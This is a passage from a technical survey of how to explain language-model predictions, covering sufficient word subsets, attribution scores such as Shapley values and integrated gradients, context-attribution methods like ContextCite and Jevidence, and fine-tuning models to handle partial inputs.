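What survived was uneven across the parts of the worked example:

| Part of the worked example | Characters removed, on average |
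|---|---|
| Notes on how a request relates to the previous one | 72.6% |
| Lists of requirement labels joined by "and" | 61.1% |
| Requirement labels, such as C1 | 53.6% |
| Logical formulas | 50.6% |
| Text of the requirements | 45.5% |
| Request labels, such as P1 | 42.6% |

Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the example's logical skeleton of labels and formulas and can do without the explanatory prose. Their figures support a weaker claim, because although the prose was removed most often, about half of the skeleton was removed too. The removal rates for each part also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 28 points.

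The researchers then generated ten new responses with each shortened prompt. At temperature zero, four of the six models matched the full-prompt results every time, while the other two sometimes left out requirements or a formula. At temperature 0.5, only three matched every time. So passing a test twice during the search did not show that a shortened prompt worked reliably, even at temperature zero, which should have removed the randomness.

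They also gave each model's shortened prompt to the other five models, which makes 30 pairs at each temperature. At temperature 0, 22 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%. Eight pairs matched the full-prompt results exactly. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 75%. Counting the unusable outputs as complete failures lowers these averages to 57% and 70%.

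Very short prompts tended to transfer badly. Gemma's prompt at temperature zero had about 90 tokens and worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 97%. Qwen 2.5 32B's prompt at temperature zero had about 63 tokens and worked on no other model, but its prompt at temperature 0.5 had about 97 tokens and worked on all five. Carter and colleagues had similarly found with beer reviews that a subset sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for another of about the same accuracy. A sufficient subset is therefore evidence about a particular model and can't show which words are essential to the task.

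All of these results are limited by the test set, which had only two inputs with two requests each, all about programming. A shortened prompt only had to preserve four formulas, so one that passes may have lost something needed for a fifth request. The subsets also differ from rationales for next-token predictions because the test inputs stayed in the prompt throughout. The search shows which parts of the worked example the model needed in addition to the request.

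A search that can reword the text can find much shorter prompts. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts. Their best method cut the prompts to about 4% of their original length for Llama 3.1 8B while keeping the outputs similar in meaning. But a reworded prompt is no longer a subset of the original, so it can't show which of the original words the model needed.

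## The case for attribution scores

A rationale either includes a word or leaves it out, but words can matter to different degrees. In the barking dogs example, "hungry" also points toward "bark", though less strongly than "loud". The rationale contains only "loud" and "dogs", so a reader who sees it alone can't tell that "hungry" had any influence. Attribution scores give every part of the context a number, so they show weak influences as well as strong ones, and a negative score can mark a word that counted against the prediction.

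Leave-one-out effects are the simplest scores of this kind, but they give no credit to repeated evidence and require a run of the model for every word. Most other methods are attempts to fix one of these two drawbacks.

### Gradients, attention and Shapley values

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as each of those numbers changes. Gradient times embedding multiplies the two and adds up the results for each token:

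score(i) = Σ_d e_id · ∂f/∂e_id

Here f is the log-probability of the target, and e_id is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. One forward and one backward pass score all the tokens. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and deleting a word is a larger change.

Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input e′, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the real input e:

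score(i) = Σ_d (e_id − e′_id) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂e_id at e′ + α(e − e′)] dα

These scores add up to f(e) − f(e′), the whole difference that the context makes compared with the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

Attention scores use weights that a transformer computes anyway. In each layer, several attention heads determine how much each position draws on the earlier ones. The simplest score for a token averages the weights from the last position to that token over all heads and layers. In the upper layers, however, the position of "dogs" already holds information from "loud", so a large weight on "dogs" may really pass on something about "loud". Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces the information back by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

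R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁, where Â_l = ½(A_l + I)

A_l is the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads. The identity matrix I represents the information that each position carries over unchanged. The last row of R contains the scores. Neither attention method uses the target token, so "bark" and "howl" get the same explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the words in S. If the words arrive one at a time in a random order, a word's Shapley value is the average change in v when it arrives:

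φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain word i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

### Two models with the same scores

The toy models from the first section are small enough for an exact calculation. Let v be 1 if the model predicts the target and 0 if it doesn't. A, B and C can arrive in six orders, and A comes before B in three of them.

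In the either-word model, v rises from 0 to 1 when the first of A and B is added, and the other adds nothing. A gets a credit of 1 in three of the six orders, so its value is ½. In the both-words model, v rises only when the second of the two is added. A gets the credit in the other three orders, so its value is again ½. B has the same value as A in each model, and C never changes v, so the Shapley values of A, B and C are ½, ½ and 0 in both models.

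Gradients require words that can be partly present. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with an output of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) for the either-word model and ab for the both-words model. These are the scores of A, B and C, using an all-absent baseline for integrated gradients:

| Method | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
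| Integrated gradients | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

Any method that is complete, treats interchangeable words alike and gives 0 to a word with no effect must return ½, ½ and 0 for both models, which explains the last two rows. A can therefore score ½ whether it is enough by itself or useless by itself. Leave-one-out and the plain gradient give different scores for the two models, but in the either-word model they give A and B the same score as the irrelevant C.

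The Shapley values show that B is as influential as A in the either-word model. A reader given only the smallest sufficient subset, {A}, would not learn this.

### Relevant features that score zero

Researchers who work on guaranteed explanations have a stronger objection, that Shapley values can be misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set under the strict guarantee. One of their examples has three features that are each 0 or 1. The output equals the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature if the first is 0. They compute v(S) by fixing the features in S and averaging the output over all values of the others.

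| Input | Output | Irreducible sufficient sets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {first, second}, {second, third} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | {first, second} | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 |

In the first row, the switch is relevant but scores 0. If only the second feature is fixed, also fixing the switch raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If only the third is fixed, also fixing the switch lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, because the output no longer depends on the third feature, and the two effects cancel. In the second row, the third feature is irrelevant but scores 1/8. When nothing else is fixed, fixing it at 1 raises the average output, even though the output doesn't depend on it at the switch's actual setting.

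*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. Approximating Shapley values adds further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's rankings with those from exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs with 6 to 10 features each, and only 113 rankings matched completely. About 70% had at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order.

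A defender of attribution scores can reply that scores and sufficient sets measure different things, so a disagreement between them refutes neither. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that the people who introduced Shapley values to this field promised more than that. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The dispute then depends on what "influence" means. The axiom gives 0 to a feature that never changes the average output v, and the third feature does change it when nothing else is fixed, so the axiom holds. But the everyday reading of the axiom, in which a score of 0 means that a feature played no part, fails.

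The objection is also weaker for language models, where nearly every word of a context is relevant under the strict guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva's suggested replacement is more useful here. It lists all the irreducible sufficient sets and scores each feature by how often it appears in them, giving more weight to smaller sets. If a set's weight is 1 divided by its size, A and B score 1 each in the either-word model and ½ each in the both-words model, so this measure does distinguish the two models. But the list can grow exponentially.

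### What a score predicts about changes to the input

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that a positive score from any complete and linear method does not guarantee that more of the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

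Suppose a loan model depends only on income, and its output is 0 at the baseline income and 1 at the applicant's. Completeness requires income's score to be 1 whether the output is still rising at the applicant's income or has already peaked and is falling, so the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Their theorem generalizes this. Someone looks only at the scores and has to decide which of two behaviors the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behavior when it is there, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it isn't, both for the least favorable model. The theorem says that

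sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight ordinary datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing there too. On the simple tables, plain gradients could do better. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, as incomes do. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two, which leaves a gap when the theorem is applied to text. A similar problem still arises in the toy models, where A scores ½ in both but deleting it changes the prediction in only one.

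*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that it is unsurprising if a simple sum of scores fails to describe a highly nonlinear model. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features, which are closer to subset explanations, can succeed. In the both-words model, for example, a score for the pair {A, B} would describe the model exactly.

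Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, as many times as needed. To find out whether a few words are enough for the prediction, the direct method is to run the model on only those words.

### Turning scores into a rationale

A list of scores becomes a rationale once someone decides how many of the top words to keep. The usual choice is a fixed number or a fixed share of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, instead choose the length separately for each text. They mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and keep the length k at which masking changes the classifier's output distribution the most:

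k* = argmax_k difference( output(x), output(x without its top k words) )

A third rule adds words in order of score until the model predicts the target again, as Carter and colleagues did with their leave-one-out ranking. The choice matters a great deal, as the toy models show. Their scores are identical, so any difference between the columns comes from the length rule (ties go to the earlier word and the shorter rationale):

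| Length rule | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | {A}, smallest | {A}, not sufficient |
| Top 2 | {A, B}, one word too many | {A, B}, smallest |
| Largest change when masked | {A, B}, one word too many | {A}, not sufficient |
| Add until the prediction returns | {A}, smallest | {A, B}, smallest |

No fixed length works for both models. Choosing the length by the largest change gives the wrong length for both, because it tests the model only without the rationale. Only the last rule, which runs the model on the words it has kept, gives the right length for both.

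Adding words in order of score can still return more words than necessary. Suppose that a set of words is sufficient if it gives the target a probability above 0.5, and that the probability starts at 0.05. An unrelated hint raises it by 0.2. A name appears five times, and any one mention raises it by 0.7, but further mentions add nothing. The five mentions split the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 0.14, while the hint has 0.2. The rule therefore adds the hint first, reaching 0.25, and then one mention, reaching 0.95. One mention alone would have been enough, at 0.75, and greedy rationalization would have found it in one step.

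Chrysostomou and Aletras tested their rule with BERT-type classifiers on four datasets. Rationales shrank from 20% of the text to 15% or 16% on three of them, and from 10% to 7% on the fourth. They measured sufficiency on a scale from 0, where the rationale supports the prediction no better than a blank input, to 1, where it supports the prediction as well as the full text. In most comparisons the shorter rationales were less sufficient, by up to 30%. Choosing the scoring method separately for each text worked better. With the length fixed, it gave significantly more sufficient rationales than a single method in 18 of 24 comparisons. No single method was best on every dataset.

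### Why "bark" and not "howl"

A score for "bark" mixes several questions. Some words make the next word a verb, others make it a noise, and others make it this noise. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate these by asking why the model predicted the target and not some other token, called the foil. The method replaces the target's log-probability with the difference between the two:

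f = log p(target | context) − log p(foil | context)

Any gradient or erasure method can then score the words for this difference. Suppose the full context gives "bark" 0.5 and "howl" 0.2, and that deletions have these effects:

| Word deleted | "bark" | "howl" | Ordinary score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0 |
| "loud" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The ordinary score is far higher for "dogs" than for "loud", but "loud" explains why one candidate next word is more likely than the other. "Dogs" makes both candidates ten times as likely, so it doesn't explain the difference.

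Rationales can be contrastive too. The top-rank test requires "bark" to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, while a contrastive test would require it to be more probable than only one foil, such as "howl". The smallest subset that passes the contrastive test can't be larger than the ordinary smallest one, since any subset that ranks "bark" first also ranks it above "howl". The foil has to be sensible, though, because almost any part of the context would make "bark" more probable than a token like "seventeen".

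### ContextCite: random deletions and a linear fit

Someone who asks a chatbot about a long document usually wants an explanation of a whole sentence or answer, and scores for 10,000 tokens would be little help. Recent methods therefore score sentences or passages. They replace the probability of one token with the probability of the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, distinguish sources that caused an answer from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the document supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. They look for causes, in four steps:

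1. Pick a random half or so of the sentences by tossing a coin for each one, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p / (1 − p)). This conversion, the logit, removes the limits at 0 and 1, which suits a linear fit.
3. Repeat with new random selections, 32 times or more.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

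The fit minimizes

Σ_j (y_j − b − w · v_j)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

up to constant factors. Here y_j is the logit in run j, v_j is a list of ones and zeros for the sentences that were present or absent, and b is an intercept. The weights w are the scores. The penalty λ pushes most of them to exactly zero, a technique known as the lasso. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a document with 98 sentences, as in one of their examples. Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences usually matter. In their tests on summaries and questions, only a small number changed the answer's probability by a factor of two or more.

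The weights from a linear fit also don't distinguish the two toy models. With the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logit is 2.2 or −2.2. If every subset counts equally and there is no penalty, A and B each get a weight of 2.2 in both models. The intercept is −1.1 in the either-word model and −3.3 in the both-words model.

| Words present | Either-word: actual, fitted | Both-words: actual, fitted |
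|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | −2.2, −1.1 | −2.2, −3.3 |
| one of them | 2.2, 1.1 | −2.2, −1.1 |
| both | 2.2, 3.3 | 2.2, 1.1 |

A positive logit means a probability above one half, and the fitted values have the right sign in every row. The complete linear model therefore identifies the sufficient subsets, at least in these simple cases. But ContextCite returns the weights without the intercept.

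Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores on answers from Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the answer's log-probability falls when the top one, three or five sentences are removed. They also measured how well the summed scores of random selections of sentences predict the ranking of those selections by the answer's actual probability. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention averages and text similarity on both measures. Attention averages came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction planted in the context first more than 95% of the time.

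### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep the leave-one-out score and make it faster to compute. They combine three shortcuts:

- **Caching.** Deleting a sentence doesn't affect the model's computations for the text before it, so the program can reuse them. This saves about half the work in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- **Paragraphs first.** The program deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effects, and scores single sentences only within those. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs takes 30 runs instead of 100, and 20 of these use a much shorter text.
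- **Smaller models.** A small model from the same family computes the probabilities of the large model's answer. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose answers combine facts from several articles, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. A version with 1 billion parameters still reached 0.88.

Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and scoring the context then takes a thirtieth of the time the large model needs to write the answer. The paragraph shortcut relies on the effects of single sentences being additive. On HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum over its sentences, which suggests that evidence is rarely repeated within a paragraph there. Evidence could still be repeated across paragraphs, which leave-one-out would miss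 even without the shortcut.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give the first method discussed here that has a guarantee. They assign each token a variable that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). They measure the output's gradient and higher derivatives in random directions at the full context, where every variable is 0. From these they extrapolate to the output with a single token deleted. A plain gradient uses only the first term of this extrapolation.

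The method can estimate all leave-one-out values to within ε using on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε evaluations, however long the context is, if the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

The constants in the proof are large, however. Guaranteeing an error of 1/256 at 90% confidence takes at least 140,000 evaluations, so the method is not guaranteed to save any on shorter contexts. Far fewer may be enough in practice. The experiment used eight random directions per trial on Llama 3.2 1B, with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues computed the effect of that passage exactly and used the method for the other 11. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

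### Learning scores from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, remove the extra runs altogether. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each attention head, using examples in which parts of the context have been deleted at random. For a new text, a sentence's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

score(sentence) = Σ_h θ_h · (attention from head h to the sentence)

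Once the weights θ are trained, the model's ordinary run supplies everything the formula needs.

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) adapt this to System One models, which are language models fine-tuned to choose from a list of answers in one pass without writing any text. They train the weights to predict leave-one-out effects and read attention from the last token and several positions before it. The earlier positions account for most of the improvement over AT2. Scoring adds 2–7% to the time a decision takes. Leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence, and ContextCite with 128 runs takes 68 to 88 times as long.

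They tested the method on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the evidence. These are the shares of questions where the top-scoring sentence or table row was one that people had marked, for two of the models:

| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3% | 85.1% |
| ContextCite, 128 runs | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| AT2 | 54.9% | 67.3% |
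| Attention from the last token | 15.6% | 23.5% |
| Random choice | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Jevidence beats the leave-one-out scores it learned to imitate, partly because the model may attend to both copies of a repeated fact.

These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They want the evidence that bears on the question, whether or not it influenced the model. Jevidence often finds the right evidence even when the model gives the wrong answer. In another test, they added a proposed answer to each of 550 questions about financial reports and asked the model whether it was correct. Replacing the true figure with a wrong one hardly affected Jevidence, while leave-one-out found the marked evidence much less often. That stability helps someone looking up sources, but it could be a defect for someone trying to find out why the model made a mistake, since the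 sentence that misled the model may not be the one that people marked.

### Answers that build on earlier steps

When a model reasons in writing, its final sentence may depend on the question mainly through the steps in between. The usual way to score the prompt adds up its direct effects on the final sentence and ignores the effects of the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that includes them. CAGE draws an arrow from each sentence to every generated sentence after it. The arrows' weights can come from any scoring method. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the weights of the arrows into each generated sentence add up to 1.

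Suppose that the final answer gets 0.2 of its weight from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.8 from an intermediate step, and that this step gets 0.5 from each of two prompt sentences. The first sentence then has a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the second has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting direct effects only, the second sentence would have scored 0. If A is the matrix of weights, all the totals come from

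A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where each power adds paths that are one step longer.

Walker and Ewetz tested this with five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In math problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted a needed sentence as covered if its score was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and by 40% on average. They also deleted prompt sentences in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the answer's probability fell. CAGE did better in every one of these tests.

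Setting negative scores to zero means the graph can't show sentences that made the answer less likely. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative values made the results considerably worse, because those values cancel or grow as they pass along the paths.

### Which of these methods test sufficiency

Most of the evidence for scores on long contexts comes from deleting the top sentences, or from comparing the scores with something other than the model's behavior on a subset:

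| Method | Evidence for the scores | Tests whether the top sentences are enough |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | effects of deletions | indirectly |
| AttriBoT | match with exact leave-one-out | no |
| Sketching | match with exact leave-one-out | no |
| AT2, as tested by Cheng and colleagues | match with human-marked evidence | no |
| Jevidence | match with human-marked evidence | no |
| CAGE | effects of deletions, coverage of needed sentences | no |

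Chrysostomou and Aletras measure sufficiency, but for classifiers of short texts. ContextCite comes closest to measuring it for long texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer again from only the sentences with the highest attribution scores. They kept 2 to 16 sentences for HotpotQA and 8 to 128 for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The new answers were better on average than those from the full context.

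That makes the method useful, but the test compared the new answers with the correct ones, not with the model's original answers. If the model was wrong at first and right the second time, that counted as a success, even though the selected sentences were not sufficient for the original answer, the one that needed explaining. Testing for sufficiency would take only one more generation, from the top sentences alone, to see whether the original answer comes back.

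## What a model does when words are missing

The result of running a language model on a few selected words can be hard to interpret, because almost none of the model's training texts have nine words in ten missing. If "loud" and "dogs" fail to produce "bark", the two words may carry too little information, or the model may handle text with missing words badly. A success can also mislead, if the model would have given the same answer to almost any fragment. Every test of sufficiency has this problem, and greedy rationalization has it at every step, because it compares hundreds of partial texts.

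### The exact prediction from a partial text

Probability theory specifies what the prediction from a partial text should be. A missing word is an unknown word, so the correct prediction is an average over everything the word could have been, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ_k p(y₂ = k | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k)

Suppose the context is "Loud" followed by one missing word, which can only be "dogs" or "wolves". After "Loud", the model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.7 and "wolves" 0.3. It gives "bark" a probability of 0.9 after "Loud dogs" and 0.1 after "Loud wolves". Then

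p(bark | Loud, gap) = 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66

"Loud" therefore passes the rank test for "bark", although it would fail a test that required the same prediction for every possible missing word, since "wolves" in the gap would change the prediction. A model is compatible if it returns this same 0.66 when it receives the partial text directly. If it returned 0.2, its prediction from the partial text would be inconsistent with its predictions from complete texts.

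The sum is harder when the rationale keeps words after the gap, because those words are evidence about what was in it. Suppose the context is "Loud", a gap and "nearby", and that "nearby" has a probability of 0.1 after "Loud dogs" but 0.4 after "Loud wolves". "Wolves" is now the likelier filler. If the predictions for "bark" are still 0.9 and 0.1, Bayes' rule gives

p(bark | Loud, gap, nearby) = (0.7 · 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.1) / (0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.4) ≈ 0.39

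A program that drew fillers from left to right would ignore "nearby" and get 0.66 again. To get the right weights, the program has to run the model on the text after the gap once for each filler. Nearly all rationales need this version of the sum because they always keep the last token of the context.

Each missing token multiplies the number of terms in the sum by the vocabulary size, and a ten-token rationale from a 100-token context leaves 90 tokens missing. In practice, researchers run the model on the partial text and treat the result as an approximation to the sum.

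### GPT-2 repeats "the"

That approximation can be very poor. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the single token "the". The model made reasonable predictions when "the" was in the first position. When they changed its position code to a later position, still with nothing before it, the top-ranked next token was "the" again. GPT-2 had not been trained on any text in which a word had a later position but no words before it.

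They also invented a small language for which the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. Each text has 17 random bits, an equals sign and a final bit that gives the majority value. They trained two small transformers on 50,000 of these texts, one in the usual way and one with each token hidden half of the time. On complete texts, both had a perplexity of 1.8. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing among, so a lower figure is better.)

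The two models differed on partial texts. After a single 1, with the other 16 bits unknown, the probability that the majority is 1 is about 0.60. After three 1s it is 0.79, and it reaches 1 only after nine. The predictions of the model trained on partial texts reflected this uncertainty, while the other model was far too confident after a few bits. A model can therefore predict well from complete texts without being compatible.

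The same example also shows that a subset can pass the rank test while providing very little evidence for the prediction. Given only the equals sign, 0 and 1 are equally likely. Adding one bit with the value 1 raises the probability of 1 to 0.60, so for a perfectly compatible model the smallest sufficient subset is the equals sign and a single 1. Compatibility ensures only that the partial prediction is the best available guess. A criterion that also required a clear lead over the runner-up would need more bits.

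### Fine-tuning on random subsets

Vafa and colleagues make existing models approximately compatible by fine-tuning them on texts with randomly chosen tokens hidden. For each text, they draw a subset S of the tokens and train the model to maximize

Σ_t log p(y_t | tokens of S before position t)

A model that maximized the average of this objective over all texts and subsets would give the true probability of the next token for every subset. Its predictions from partial and full contexts would then be consistent, because both would match the same source. Real models don't reach this maximum. Because fine-tuning trains them to predict the actual text rather than their own full-context predictions, the two kinds of prediction can still disagree where the model is wrong.

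The choice of subsets matters because drawing S uniformly from all possible subsets would train the model on many half-empty texts but on practically no long texts cut down to the size of a rationale. A uniform draw is the same as tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each token. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can read, the tosses would leave between 464 and 560 tokens 99% of the time, and the probability of keeping fewer than ten is below 10⁻²⁸⁴.

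To fix this, Vafa and colleagues use the full context half of the time. Otherwise, they choose at random how many tokens to keep, with every number from 1 to the full length equally likely, and then keep a random subset of that size. This leaves about one text in 200 with ten tokens or fewer.

They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in this way, which took 15 hours on one GPU. Its perplexity on complete texts fell from 18.3 to 17.1. They attribute the improvement to the test texts being more similar to the fine-tuning data than to GPT-2's original training data, but the result at least shows that fine-tuning didn't make the model worse at predicting complete texts.

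Fine-tuning made greedy rationales much shorter. In one set of tests, the context mentions landing in a country such as Japan, followed by a digression about a dream and then a prompt for the capital. Across this and similar templates, the average rationale had 13.1 tokens without fine-tuning and 7.1 with it. The share of rationales that avoided the digression entirely rose from 30% to 43%. With or without fine-tuning, the rationales always included the key word, such as "Japan". Many of the extra tokens in the longer rationales probably made the input more like ordinary text and did little to help predict the capital.

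### Questions reduced to a single word

In classifiers and question-answering models, by contrast, missing words tend to make the subsets too short. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They gave one model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the correct answer, his Colorado Springs experiments, with confidence 0.78. When they cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

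The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about an image. Only the question or the second sentence was shortened, usually to one or two words, while the paragraph, first sentence or image was left complete. People given the shortened versions did much worse than the models. Most also had little or no preference for these versions over ones with the same number of randomly chosen words.

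Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for being confident about the correct label, and nothing in it teaches the model to be unsure about an input that supports no label. Stopping the training earlier did not solve the problem. They instead fine-tuned the models with a second goal, which was to be as uncertain as possible about shortened inputs:

maximize Σ log p(label | full input) + λ Σ H(p(· | shortened input))

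H is the entropy, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, and the shortened inputs became somewhat longer and easier for people to understand:

| Task | Words left, before and after fine-tuning | Human score on full inputs | Human score on shortened inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3, 5.0 | 81% | 32%, 52% |
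| Sentence pairs (scores for entailment only) | 1.5, 2.2 | 76% | 28%, 32% |
| Questions about an image | 2.3, 2.9 | 76% | 41%, 52% |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence in the answer fell to 0.52.

A language model is less likely than a classifier to reach the target by accident, because it chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, while a classifier has to choose one of a few labels even when its input is nearly empty. This may be why poor handling of missing words made GPT-2's rationales too long and the classifier's subsets too short. A language model could still reach the target by accident when only a few next tokens are plausible, for example after a yes-or-no question.

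Nonsensical subsets can also show what a model has learned. In another example, the paragraph says where two football teams practiced, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure removed "Broncos" first, and the model kept giving the right answer with about the same confidence. Feng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the model rather than the method, since the answer should have depended on the team's name. They also fed 150 shortened sentence pairs to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction for 81% of them, far above chance for three possible labels. Both models had therefore probably learned the same superficial patterns from the dataset.

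A model fine-tuned on random subsets may predict well on typical ones but still predict badly on the few that a search selects. A search looks for the subsets with the highest scores, and these include any on which the model happens to be overconfident. As a comparison, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on inputs that they had shortened to the same lengths by removing words at random, and this did not make the leftover words any more sensible. The parallel with Vafa and colleagues' method isn't exact, because they train models to predict the actual next token, while Feng and colleagues trained for uncertainty.

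Bassan, Eliav and Gur make the related criticism that arbitrary masking leaves open which features to hide and how many. Vafa and colleagues' sampling settles how many to hide, because it covers every possible number of tokens. Sufficient subset training deals with the choice of features by training the network on the subsets it selects.

### Explanations that depend on the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that when removing words changes a trained model's prediction, the removal is unambiguously the cause. They reject the common objection that no one can tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. What the model would have predicted if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

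Their own objection is that people assume an explanation reflects what the model learned from its training data, but when an input is unlike anything in that data, the prediction depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random initial weights. They give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's MASK token and compares the results. The model never learned what to predict from the MASK token, because the token never appeared in the sentiment training, yet every explanation would rely on that prediction.

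Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They consider this equivalent to Vafa and colleagues' method when an attention mask hides the other tokens. Training with these copies lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

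Retraining also made many explanations score worse. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the best subsets from a random search had an average ERASER sufficiency score of −0.02 with ordinary models, which looks nearly perfect, and 0.15 with the retrained models. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets, but comprehensiveness worsened on all of them. Hase and colleagues conclude that the original scores were too favorable, because it is easier to find a subset that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are strange. Choosing the ordinary model because its explanations score better would therefore be a mistake.

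### Does fine-tuning change the model being explained?

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, object to the fine-tuning that Vafa and colleagues' method requires. They argue that it takes too much computing power for large language models, and that the resulting explanation may describe the reasoning of the fine-tuned model instead of the original. They tested six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters but ran greedy rationalization on only one of them, which has 354 million parameters, because of the computing power needed for fine-tuning.

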